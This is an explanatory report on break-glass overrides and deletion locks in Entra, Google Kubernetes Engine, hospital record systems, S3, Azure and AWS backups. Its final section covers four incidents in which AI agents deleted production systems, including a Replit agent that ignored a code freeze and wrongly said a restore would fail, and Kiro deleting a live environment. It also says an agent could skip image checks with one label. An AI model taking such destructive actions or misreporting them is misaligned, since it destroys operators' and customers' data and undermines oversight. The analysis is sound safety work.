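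Companies use break-glass access to sign in when the usual method fails, or to deploy software that a policy would otherwise block. Hospitals use it to open patient records, and studies of their logs show how an exception can become routine.

### Emergency accounts in Microsoft Entra

Companies use Microsoft Entra ID to manage staff accounts and sign-ins. Its broadest role is Global Administrator. If no Global Administrator can sign in, nobody at the company can fix the settings that keep them out.

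A failure outside Entra can lock administrators out. Some companies have Entra pass sign-ins to another system, called an identity provider, and an outage there blocks everyone who depends on it. Administrators who confirm their identity by phone can also lose access when the cell network fails.

Microsoft advises organizations to create at least two emergency accounts with the Global Administrator role. The accounts exist only in Microsoft's cloud, so they don't depend on another identity provider. They use a different sign-in method from the administrators' everyday accounts. If administrators normally use a phone app, the emergency accounts could use a security key, a small device that proves its holder's identity.

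Microsoft removes several ordinary restrictions from these accounts because each restriction could block access in an emergency. It exempts the accounts from any rule that could refuse a sign-in, such as one that checks the device. Their role is permanently active, whereas other administrators may have to activate theirs on request. The emergency accounts' credentials must also not expire from lack of use.

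Physical security has to make up for much of this. Microsoft recommends storing the credentials in fireproof safes in separate locations and allowing only people on an approved list to use them, from a designated secure computer. A factory that keeps a master key to its workers' padlocks has to restrict access to the key in much the same way.

Microsoft also describes how to set up an alert for sign-ins to the emergency accounts. A monitoring service searches the sign-in log at regular intervals and notifies other administrators by email, text or phone if it finds even one. Each company chooses its own interval, which should be short because whoever signed in has full control until somebody reads the alert and responds.

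After every alert, a review team preserves the logs and works out whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. It then checks what the person did. The logs may not show who signed in, because Microsoft's standard design doesn't assign an emergency account to any one person. A register at the safe would help identify them. Microsoft also allows a separate emergency account for each administrator, which improves accountability and lets administrators respond from other locations, but gives the company more credentials to protect.

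The company should test the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever IT staff change. Staff sign in, perform an administrative task and confirm that the alert goes off. They also update the list of authorized people. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that without such tests, a company may discover in a crisis that the credentials have expired, the accounts no longer work or nobody receives the alerts.

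Like the US lockout rule, this design requires a written procedure and trained people before anything goes wrong. But the lockout rule also requires an employer to verify certain facts each time before removing a lock. With an emergency account, the person who opens the safe decides whether the emergency is real, and the review team checks that decision later.

### Deploying an image that the policy blocks

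Google Cloud's Binary Authorization checks a container *image*, the packaged file from which a container starts, before Kubernetes runs it. For example, a company can use it to accept only signed images, which keeps out software that skipped its normal build and tests.

The example in Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* starts with a policy that blocks every image. A user tries to start a pod and gets an error that includes the policy's name. The user then adds one label, `image-policy.k8s.io/break-glass: "true"`, to the pod's configuration and resubmits it. Kubernetes creates the pod because the label makes it skip the policy check.

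Google's instructions don't require an approver, a reason or a separate permission to add the label. So presumably anyone who can create pods in the cluster can add it, including an AI agent using its operator's credentials.

Administrators could restrict the label with a validating admission policy, like the one for reopening nodes. The policy would also have to cover an older annotation that Google still accepts, and the templates from which controllers create pods. When a controller creates a pod, the request comes from the controller's account, so a policy that checked only pods couldn't identify who put the label in the template.

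Google records every use of break-glass in its audit log, and a company can set up alerts for these entries. The entry appears even if the image would have met the policy, so a reviewer has to examine the image to find out whether the deployment broke the policy.

The label has no expiry time, and Google's example ends with the user deleting the pod and removing the label. If an engineer adds the label to a template during an emergency and forgets to remove it, every later version deployed from that template will also skip the check. Cloud Run, another Google service for running containers, requires a written justification, but Google Cloud warns that the setting can make all subsequent deployments bypass enforcement with the same justification. A routine release months later could still be logged with an old outage as its justification.

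### What a later review can't undo

A check before use can prevent harm but makes everyone wait, including those with a good reason. Review afterwards lets people act at once, and it can still deter misuse and help the team undo reversible damage. For example, the team can replace a faulty image that was deployed with the break-glass label. If somebody uses an emergency account to give a friend administrator rights, a reviewer can find the change and revoke those rights.

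But a reviewer can't make a person forget a medical record, retrieve customer data that a malicious image has already sent to a stranger, or restore a deleted database that has no backup. In these cases, the review comes too late for the people affected, though it may still identify the person responsible and help prevent a repetition.

Automated medicine cabinets in hospitals have a similar override, which lets nurses take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. According to *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, frequent overrides in non-urgent cases endanger patients by bypassing the pharmacist. Finding an override in the log can't reverse a dose of the wrong drug that a patient has already received.

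According to the research, some overrides also happen for reasons other than emergencies, such as queues at the cabinet, late prescriptions and confusion about when the rules allow an override. One proposal is to make nurses state the medical reason for each override, so that administrators can find and fix the underlying problem.

### Overuse in Norwegian hospitals

Hospital record systems usually give staff access according to their role and department, but patients sometimes need care from staff whom those rules don't cover. Norwegian systems therefore had two overrides. Staff could use the general one, called *aktualisering* (roughly, "making current"), to open a record outside their normal permissions if they gave a reason. The other was for emergencies. It typically required staff to give a reason and re-enter their password, and then showed them only part of the record for a limited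 time.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analyzed access logs from a hospital record system that relied heavily on such overrides. They found that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons for overrides came from a preset list or were uninformative.

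Hystad's *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), a Norwegian master's thesis, gives figures from Røstad's later doctoral work, probably based on the same log. Over one month at eight hospitals in Central Norway, staff used the general override 17 percent of the times they opened a record.

Hystad also reports 54,096 uses of the general override and 67 of the emergency one, but these are probably counts of patients. He puts the 67 cases at 0.07 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 96,000, while 54,096 would be 17 percent of about 318,000. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* summarizes what appears to be the same study. It reports that about 45 percent of the system's users authorized themselves to open patient records. They opened about half of 100,000 records this way, which agrees with Hystad's figure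 if the 54,096 are patients.

The emergency override itself was therefore rare, perhaps because people take an override more seriously when it has a separate name and purpose. But staff also had little need for it, because the general override would usually let them in. Norway's health-sector security code requires hospitals to follow up each emergency access as an irregularity, which is manageable for 67 patients a month but not for 54,000.

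Røstad and Edsberg used the more informative reasons in the log to work out how normal permissions could meet the same needs. The reasons Røstad later recommended adding to the preset list describe ordinary hospital work, such as handling referrals, seeing outpatients and answering questions from a patient's family. One covered patients who were on a ward but not correctly registered in the administrative system, so staff could not open their records.

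A longer list makes the log more informative, but staff still have to override the system to do their jobs. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), recommends basing permissions on the process of care instead, so that a referral, for example, gives the receiving doctor access to the record. *Experience-based access management* proposes a similar use of logs. An organization compares the access its system enforces with the access that professional and legal standards call for, then adjusts the rules.

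#### Reviewing a million accesses a month

Later Norwegian evidence is consistent with this. Hystad cites a 2008 project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where staff used the general override for about 15 percent of the documents they opened. A third of the heaviest users didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. In October 2010, the hospital's staff looked up records more than a million times. If the share was still 15 percent, reviewers checking only overrides would have had about 150,000 entries to read for that month.

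*Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 report on four hospital trusts by Norway's national audit office (Riksrevisjonen), found that the preset reasons for access fitted the work badly and that the systems accepted any word or character as a justification. None of the trusts systematically checked the logs on its own initiative, and the few checks they made were mostly at a patient's request. The auditors concluded that whether a trust discovered snooping would be almost a matter of chance. At two trusts, staff had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, so even a careful reviewer could have blamed the wrong person.

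Software can narrow the search for snooping. In a pilot project at Oslo University Hospital, a program compared about 7.3 million lookups with suspicious patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. People can investigate that many, but the program probably missed many cases. Between 13.6 and 17.6 percent of staff in two Norwegian surveys said they had read confidential information without a professional reason.

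Logging can also discourage legitimate use. In one of the surveys Hystad cites, 5.1 percent of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the system would record it. In another, 14.7 percent agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had kept them from reading such information. A hospital that responds to overuse with more warnings and stricter reviews may therefore deter some staff from looking up information they need to treat a patient.

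These figures don't predict how often engineers will bypass a deployment policy. When in doubt, hospitals deliberately favor access because a doctor without the record may harm the patient, while most safety-critical systems refuse it. But the cause of the overuse could easily arise in a software company. If a policy blocks ordinary releases every week, engineers will get used to adding the break-glass label, and a malicious deployment will be hard to pick out among the routine ones.

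### The cost of waiting during an outage

Engineers have a good argument for overrides that need no approval. Suppose an outage costs an online shop $1,000 a minute, and it takes 20 minutes to wake an approver and explain the problem. The shop loses $20,000 before anyone can start the repair. Approval is worth this delay only if it prevents more harm than it costs:

*p* × *H* > *c* × *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the approver stops a harmful change, *H* is the harm the change would have done, *c* is the cost of the outage per minute, and *t* is the wait in minutes. If approvers stop one harmful emergency change in 50, *H* has to exceed $1 million for waiting to be worthwhile. A faulty release that the shop can reverse in ten minutes costs about $10,000, so on these numbers the engineer should deploy without waiting. A change that could permanently destroy the shop's customer records might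 well cost more than $1 million, so it should wait for approval even during an outage.

An engineer who wants to bypass approval during an outage is poorly placed to estimate the risks, because the damage from the outage grows by the minute and is easy to measure, while the harm the change might do is uncertain. An operator waiting for a padlocked conveyor faces the same pressure. A software team can reduce this pressure by deciding beforehand which changes are reversible enough to go ahead without approval.

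The approval system may also have failed. Microsoft describes a case in which every Global Administrator needs approval to activate the role, but the organization never selected any approvers or has since removed them all from its directory. If none were selected, Entra defaults to administrators whose roles are active, but here there are none. Nobody can approve a request, so the organization can't administer its own accounts. An emergency account that needed the same approval would be locked out too.

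If Google's Binary Authorization service is unavailable or takes too long, the image can deploy without a check, according to Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*, and the log records that the check did not take place. Engineers call this *failing open*. It prevents an outage in the policy service from blocking an urgent repair, and nobody has to decide to use an override. But it also allows every other image that people deploy during the outage, including any that the policy would have blocked.

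### Making fast overrides safer

A company can avoid much of the delay without letting everyone use an override, mainly by authorizing people in advance. If three engineers on the night rota have the training and authority to use the emergency account, the one on duty doesn't need to ask for permission. The company could also require two people to open the safe. This would involve a second person in the decision without relying on software that may be down, but it only works if two authorized people can reach the safe quickly.

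An override with a narrow scope limits the damage from a mistake. An engineer who needs to deploy a repair to the checkout page should be able to bypass the policy for that one program, not for the whole cluster. Riksrevisjonen found that the general override at the University Hospital of North Norway had a broad scope. When one employee used it, the patient's record also became available to other staff for 24 hours, including across the boundary between psychiatry and the rest of the hospital.

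Narrow access doesn't work for every emergency. In *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, Merill (2025) argues that an emergency identity in Entra needs the broad Global Administrator role because it is hard to predict what will go wrong. This is reasonable for a last resort, when nobody can sign in. The argument is less persuasive for a failed release, because a company knows it will sometimes need to deploy an urgent repair. The company can set up a narrow override for those repairs and reserve the emergency accounts for lockouts.

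Automatic expiry addresses the problem of forgotten break-glass labels. Hospital staff who use the general override in DIPS, a widely used Norwegian record system, get access for one day unless they choose a different period. A break-glass deployment could similarly have a deadline by which the company must approve the image or replace it. Shutting the program down at the deadline could cause a second outage, so alerting the person responsible may be safer.

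The access someone gets by using an override can sensibly expire, but the override itself should remain available. Microsoft keeps the emergency role permanently active because an expired account would be useless in an emergency. The company can still end an individual use by signing the account out and replacing its credentials after the review.

A team can also reduce its need for overrides by preparing to roll back. If the latest release breaks the checkout page, for example, the team can deploy the previous image, which should pass the policy again if the policy hasn't changed. The team has to practise this, because the new release may have altered the database in a way that stops the old version from working.

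With these measures, the argument from outage costs supports a fast override for a few trained people and for changes the company can reverse. It doesn't support a break-glass label that anyone who can create a pod may use. It also doesn't justify fast access to actions with permanent effects, except when waiting could cause permanent harm, as in a hospital.

### Emergency access for agents

Published guidance barely covers whether an AI agent should have break-glass access. Microsoft wrote its procedure for people, who can attend training, answer a review team's questions and take a security key out of a safe. An agent can't retrieve the key, so the design keeps it from using the account on its own. But an administrator who signs in with the emergency account and asks an agent to fix the problem gives the agent Global Administrator powers.

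Merill's post discusses giving emergency access to a *service principal*, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person, as a backup if the emergency accounts fail. His poll on the idea drew 817 votes and showed no clear consensus. He proposes keeping the private key on a hardware device that never releases it, sending an immediate alert whenever the identity signs in, and running a separate system to check that the monitoring works. He means the identity to be used by a person in an emergency, and doesn't propose that a program decide when an emergency exists. If a company kept the key in an ordinary file instead, any agent able to read the file could sign in.

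*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026) is a draft concept paper from the US standards agency that was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. NIST asked for views on identifying and authorizing agents, auditing them, proving afterwards who did what, and limiting prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. Emergency access isn't among the topics listed in NIST's announcement, though it would fit under authorization and auditing. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November 2026.

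## Storage locks that need a second approver or cannot be lifted

A later review can't bring back a deleted file that has no backup, so cloud providers also sell locks that block deletion. Some cannot be overridden until a date chosen in advance. Others let an administrator override them, but only after somebody else agrees.

### Retention periods and legal holds

Object Lock, a feature of Amazon's S3 storage service, stops people from deleting or overwriting stored files. Companies use it to keep records that the law requires and to protect data from ransomware and accidents.

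According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, Object Lock works only with versioning turned on, and each lock protects a single version of a file. Users can still upload new versions under the same name. If a company locks a price list for 30 days and someone uploads a new one on day 15, S3 accepts the upload and keeps the old version locked for the remaining 15 days.

A *retention period* ends on a set date. An administrator can choose one for a single version or a default for a whole *bucket*, the container where S3 keeps files. Anyone with permission to set retention periods can also extend them. An uploader's setting overrides the bucket's default, so a company that needs a minimum period should write it into the bucket's access policy.

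A *legal hold* has no end date, so it suits a company that expects an audit but doesn't know when the audit will finish. Any user with permission to place legal holds can also remove them, so normal release and override need the same permission, as with Terraform's lock files.

AWS also has an *event hold*, which locks a file until somebody releases the hold and for a set time afterwards. If that time is a year and somebody releases the hold by mistake, the company has a year to notice the error and extend the lock before it expires.

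### One deletion request in each mode

Every retention period has one of two modes. In *governance mode*, people with a special permission can delete the file early or change its lock. In *compliance mode*, nobody can delete the file early, shorten the period or change the mode. This applies even to the account's *root user*, the owner's login, which normally has full access.

Suppose an accountant stores a payroll file and locks it until the end of 2032. In 2027, an engineer clearing out old files tries to delete it. Her first request gives the file's name but no version ID. In either mode, S3 returns a success response but only places a *delete marker* on top of the file. The file looks deleted, but the locked version is still stored and still costs money.

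She then tries to delete that specific version, and S3 denies access. In governance mode, she can override the lock if she has the bypass permission and adds a header to the request to invoke it. In compliance mode, S3 denies the request even with that permission and header.

| Request | Governance mode | Compliance mode | Legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the file by name | S3 adds a marker and keeps the version | S3 adds a marker and keeps the version | S3 adds a marker and keeps the version |
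| Delete the specific version | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Delete the version with the bypass permission and header | Deleted | Refused | Refused until somebody removes the hold |

The header should make an override deliberate, like GitHub's `--admin` option. But Amazon's web console includes the header by default, so an engineer with the bypass permission can override the lock there without realizing it. A company can reduce this risk by giving the permission to a separate account that nobody uses for everyday work.

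The only way to override compliance mode is to delete the whole AWS account. AWS offers a similar lock for backups, called Backup Vault Lock. After a customer closes an account, AWS keeps the backups for 90 days in case the customer reopens it, then deletes them even if they were locked. A company that relies on compliance mode must therefore restrict who can close the account.

### Azure Backup: a second administrator

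Microsoft's Azure Backup service can require a second person's agreement before an administrator weakens the protection of backups, a feature called *multi-user authorization*. In the setup described in Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard*, a backup administrator runs the *vault*, where the backups are, and a different person, the security administrator, owns a separate resource called a *Resource Guard*. Before a protected operation on the vault, Azure checks that the backup administrator also has permission on the Guard.

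A Guard can cover operations such as deleting backups, shortening how long the vault keeps them, and turning off immutability, a setting that prevents early deletion. The security administrator can exempt most of these operations, but turning off *soft delete*, which keeps deleted backups for a while so they can be recovered, and disconnecting the vault from the Guard are always covered. The backup administrator needs the security administrator's help to remove the restraint, whereas GitHub's administrators can often edit the rule that restrains them.

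To delete the backups of a finished project, the backup administrator requests a temporary role on the Guard, and the security administrator approves or denies the request. If the security administrator doesn't respond within 24 hours, the backup administrator has to submit a new request, according to Microsoft's *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*. An approved role lasts for the period requested, up to a maximum number of hours that the company sets. If the security administrator assigns the role by hand instead, it lasts until somebody removes it.

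The approval is for a role, so it isn't tied to the deletion she asked about. While the role is active, she can presumably perform every operation the Guard protects, on any of her vaults connected to it. Keeping the role active for only a short period limits what else she can do.

One administrator could hold both positions, which would defeat the protection. Microsoft tells customers to prevent this, but they have to keep the permissions separate themselves. Broad rights to the Guard's *subscription* (a group of Azure resources with its own billing and access rules) are enough to cause the problem. Microsoft therefore recommends putting the Guard in a different subscription or, for the strongest separation, in a different *tenant*, which has its own directory of users. Using a different tenant is also the hardest option to set up and test.

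Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* warns that if a company forgets to name an approver, the system automatically approves every request for the role. Microsoft advises customers to test that Azure blocks protected operations, but Azure would still block a tester who lacks the role, so this test would miss the mistake. The tester also has to request the role and check whether a person is asked to approve it.

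The Guard doesn't protect the original data. Someone with access to the live database can still delete it without the security administrator's approval, though the backups should survive.

### AWS: a team that approves recovery

AWS's *multi-party approval* works with *logically air-gapped vaults*, which are backup vaults with extra isolation. These vaults are always in compliance mode, according to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, so nobody can delete their backups early and there is no such deletion to approve. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* instead lists four protected operations for these vaults: giving another account access to restore from the vault, revoking that access, attaching an approval team and detaching it.

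The approval route is for a company that has lost control of its account. If an intruder takes over the root login, the backups are safe, but the company needs AWS Support to get back into the account. If the company has an approval team, it can instead request access from a separate recovery account. Once the team agrees, that account gets an access point that lets it restore the backups but not change or delete them.

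An approval team must have at least three approvers and require at least two approvals, according to AWS's *Create an approval team*. In AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*, a company manages the team in a second AWS organization, so an intruder who controls the first can't simply replace the approvers. The team itself must approve being detached or having its members changed. AWS's *Requester tasks* explains that attaching the first team to a vault needs no team approval, so the company should do this before an intruder can attach their own.

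Each approval covers a single request. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a request expires after 24 hours, and an approver who doesn't answer counts as having rejected it. When enough approvers agree, AWS immediately carries out the operation with the requester's permissions. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* adds that the requester must still have those permissions at that moment. Unlike the backup administrator in Azure, the requester therefore never holds a temporary role that could be used for something else.

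AWS advises against making anyone both requester and approver. Someone who is both still needs another person's vote, because at least two votes are required. An administrator of the login system used to be a greater threat, since they could reset the approvers' credentials and vote in their place. To prevent this, AWS (2026) began in February to email approvers a six-digit code that they must enter within ten minutes to vote. In May, AWS (2026) announced the same check for votes on air-gapped vaults. An intruder who can read the approvers' email could presumably still vote in their place.

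Like GitHub's delegated bypass, both schemes take the decision away from the person waiting but let the approver decide what to check. AWS shows approvers who made the request and from which account, but the requester doesn't have to give a reason. Microsoft tells approvers to approve a request if it is genuine, but doesn't specify how to verify that. An AI agent with the requester's credentials would have to wait for the same approval, but a hurried approver might agree without checking the request.

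### Deletion-protection flags

Many cloud databases have a simpler safeguard, a setting that blocks deletion while it is on. Amazon's database service, RDS, has had one since 2018. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) says the block applies in the web console, on the command line and in the API, so a script can't get around it by avoiding the console.

But an account can turn the flag off by editing the database's settings. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* gives this as the normal first step before deletion, and the change causes no outage. Editing and deleting are separate operations, so a company could allow an account to do only one of them. However, an account that manages databases often needs both permissions, because it has to resize or reconfigure databases as well as delete them. It can then switch off the flag and delete the database in two commands.

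The flag still helps prevent accidents. If a cleanup script tries to delete the production database by mistake, it gets an error and the database survives. The flag gives much less protection against someone determined to delete the database, or against an AI agent that tries to get around the error. It is on by default for databases that people create in the console.

The security vendor Elastic warns that an intruder with privileged access can switch off deletion protection before deleting a database. Its detection rule, *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled*, detects the change, but the team has little time to react if the deletion follows immediately.

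Whoever deletes an RDS database also chooses whether to make a final snapshot and whether to keep the automated backups. If they decline both, RDS deletes the automated backups in the same region but keeps any manual snapshots. AWS Support may be able to recover a database up to six days after it was deleted by mistake. Backups under a separate lock protect better against an agent that can delete a database and its backups together, as happened at the company PocketOS.

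### When the approvers are away

A second approver can be unavailable just when the company needs its backups. For an AWS team that needs two approvals from three people, the chance of getting them in time is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

where *p* is each person's chance of answering within 24 hours. If *p* is 80 percent and the three act independently, the team approves a genuine request about 90 percent of the time. If all three had to approve, the figure would fall to 51 percent. With five approvers and two required approvals, it would exceed 99 percent, but an intruder would then have five people to deceive and would still need only two of them. The real odds are worse during holidays, when several people may be away at once.

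AWS recommends requiring fewer approvals than the team has members. A team of three that requires two approvals can still get stuck permanently if two members leave the company, because the remaining one can't approve a recovery or replacements for them. In March 2026, AWS added test requests that show which approvers respond, and *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends running them every 90 days.

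Even with these delays, using a recovery team can be quicker than regaining access to a lost account through AWS Support. But AWS advises against using multi-party approval for operations that can't wait.

### The cost of a lock nobody can lift

If a lock has no override, a mistake in setting it lasts until the lock expires. Suppose an engineer uploads 50 terabytes of test data to a bucket that locks everything for seven years in compliance mode. At $20 per terabyte a month, the company will pay $84,000 to store data it doesn't want.

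A typing error can be much more expensive. Seven years is about 2,557 days, and an extra zero would make it about 70 years. Backup Vault Lock accepts retention periods of up to 36,500 days, about a century, and keeps a backup forever if its retention is set to "Always". Administrators can prevent such errors by setting a maximum retention period. New backup jobs with a longer period then fail, although backups already in the vault keep their old settings. S3 buckets can have a similar limit.

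A compliance lock in AWS Backup Vault Lock becomes permanent after a *grace time* of at least three days, during which administrators can still change or remove it. AWS reports the vault as locked from the start, so an auditor has to check the lock date to learn whether the lock is permanent yet. On the command line, the command creates a governance lock unless it sets the length of the grace time.

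A permanent lock can conflict with a duty to erase data. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to have organizations erase their personal data, with exceptions. One is for data that the law requires the organization to keep, which may cover a payroll file but wouldn't cover a customer list put in the same bucket by mistake. If a customer on that list demanded erasure, the company could not delete the file without closing its cloud account. Some companies encrypt each person's data with a separate key so that they can destroy the key instead, but they have to set this up before storing the data, and a regulator may not accept it as erasure.

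These problems mostly affect companies that lock more than they need to. A company can test its settings in governance mode first, as AWS suggests, and use buckets without compliance locks for data it may have to erase. It should also limit who can set retention periods, because anyone with that permission can create a lock that nobody can undo.

### Why retention can do without an override

A retention lock ends on a set date, which the storage service can check even if the person who set the lock has left the company. A Terraform state lock should end when its holder has stopped work, which S3 can't check, so somebody has to be able to force-unlock it.

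Expiry is also safer for retention locks than for mutual-exclusion locks, where a slow holder may still be writing when the lock expires. When a payroll file's retention period ends, nobody is in the middle of using the lock. The file can then be deleted, but it remains until somebody deletes it.

Retention locks also disrupt less work than mutual-exclusion locks. Colleagues can still read the locked file and upload new versions, so a retention lock that lasts too long mainly costs money and occasionally causes legal problems. A mutual-exclusion lock works by blocking other writers, so every extra hour delays someone's work.

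A mutual-exclusion lock can do without a manual override if it expires within seconds or minutes and the resource rejects late writes. Waiting for the lock to expire is quicker than finding someone to clear it. The holder would have to keep renewing such a short lock during work that can take hours, such as a large Terraform run.

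## Four incidents in which AI agents changed production systems

In four widely reported incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted production databases or infrastructure, meaning the live systems customers use rather than the copies developers build and test on. Each time, people had relied on a safeguard that did not stop the deletion. Whether the agent overrode that safeguard depends on details that only a few people saw, and most of them had an interest in the answer. After a data loss, customers and vendors tend to blame each other, with vendors pointing to the customer's settings.

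### Replit: a freeze in capital letters

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for members of SaaStr, a community he founded for software businesses. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's production database. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

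SaaStr had declared a freeze before the deletion, but its own account shows that the freeze was only an instruction to the agent. SaaStr gave the instruction repeatedly, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and found that Replit had no way to enforce it. Fortune's description of a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to production systems makes it sound like a platform setting. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that Fortune quotes. He called it unacceptable and acknowledged the complaints about freezes, but did not suggest that the agent had bypassed an existing block.

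Even an enforced code freeze might not have saved the data. A read-only branch on GitHub, for example, blocks changes to a program's code, but the customer records are in a database, which an agent can empty without editing any code. SaaStr needed a barrier between the agent and the live records, but the app's test version used the live database, not a separate one as SaaStr had assumed. Replit confirmed in an announcement carried by the news feed PulseAugur that its apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data. The agent could therefore reach the live records in its ordinary work, without finding anyone's password.

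When Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards, it said it had panicked on seeing empty query results. Several accounts repeat this as the cause, but it is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it matches what led to the command. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work, but he then restored it. SaaStr calls this deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain the wrong answer without intent to deceive. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

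Within 72 hours, by SaaStr's count, Masad announced separate databases for development and production, better restore functions and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

Separating the databases did more to protect live data. Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, says the agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps, the agent can still view live data, but only through a read-only copy. Its work can still affect production indirectly, because publishing an app applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. If the agent removes a column of phone numbers during development, publishing the app would delete customers' phone numbers. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the user's approval,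 so a user who reads the warning can stop the deletion.

### Kiro: two accounts of an outage at Amazon

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also uses internally. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, describes a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that the tool determined the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue, which the report does not specify, without intervening.

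Employees also said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. They said the engineers had not required a second person's approval before the changes, although this was the normal practice.

Amazon disputed the report in a public statement, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It attributed the interruption to user error, a misconfigured *role*, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. No customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before acting, and that the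 engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

The two accounts conflict less than the dispute between them suggests. Both describe an engineer's access that was broad enough for the damage, and Amazon does not deny that its agent was involved, though it denies that this mattered. Its statement gives no duration and does not address the reported deletion. The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* quotes an email to Reuters in which an AWS spokesperson called the event "brief", but 13 hours is not brief by most standards.

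Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. The role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent deleted a running service in order to repair it, when an engineer might have tried something smaller first. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither the article nor Amazon's statement gives figures. The phrase "user error, not AI error" implies that only one of them can be the cause, but excessive permissions and a bad decision by the agent can both contribute to an outage.

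Amazon and the Financial Times disagree most sharply about a second outage. Amazon employees told the newspaper that an older tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* later added an AWS spokesperson's clarification that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore did not dispute that the outage had happened, only which part of the company it had affected.

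Two safeguards could have stopped the December deletion. The first was Kiro's request for authorization. Either the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had set Kiro to act without asking, and it is unclear from either account which happened. The senior employee described an agent working without intervention, which suggests that Kiro had been set to act without asking.

The other safeguard was approval by a second person. If Amazon's systems enforced this and the misconfigured role was exempt, the agent used an override much like a GitHub bypass list. If approval was only a custom among engineers, the agent had nothing to override. Afterwards, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. This suggests that review had not been mandatory before, at least not everywhere, though it might also mean that Amazon closed an exemption. Neither account explains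 how engineers restored the service.

### DataTalks.Club: the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev, who lost his own systems, gives the clearest account of the four. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* describes how the agent Claude Code destroyed the course platform of DataTalks.Club on the night of 26 February 2026. He calls the incident his own fault, which makes his account more credible. *Incident 1424* in the AI Incident Database gives the same date and sequence of events, but it draws on his post and one news article, so it adds little independent confirmation.

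Grigorev wanted to move another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The agent advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, which he already managed with Terraform, but he added it to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had also recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform on the new computer, Terraform had no record of the course platform and started to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but it had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to use Amazon's command-line tool to find and delete only the duplicates.

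Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the new one. Grigorev did not notice this at the time. The agent then wrote that it would switch to `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. Its reason was that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This reasoning would have been sound with the new state file, which listed the duplicates. Grigorev found it logical and let the command run.

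| Step | What the state file lists | What exists on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run on the new computer | Nothing | Course platform |
| After Grigorev cancels the run | Duplicates | Course platform and duplicates |
| After the agent unpacks the archive | Course platform | Course platform and any remaining duplicates |
| After `terraform destroy` | Nothing | Any remaining duplicates |

The table is based on how Terraform works; Grigorev does not say which duplicates remained by then. With the old file in place, the command would have deleted the real platform and left the duplicates it was meant to remove. The losses included the database, the private network, the load balancers, and two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

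#### Why a state lock would not have helped

A state lock only blocks a second run while another is in progress. The agent was doing one thing after another, and Grigorev does not describe anyone else using Terraform that night. If he had kept the state on S3 with locking turned on, the destroy command would have acquired the lock normally, deleted the platform and released the lock. During the deletion, the lock would have prevented a colleague's run from interfering.

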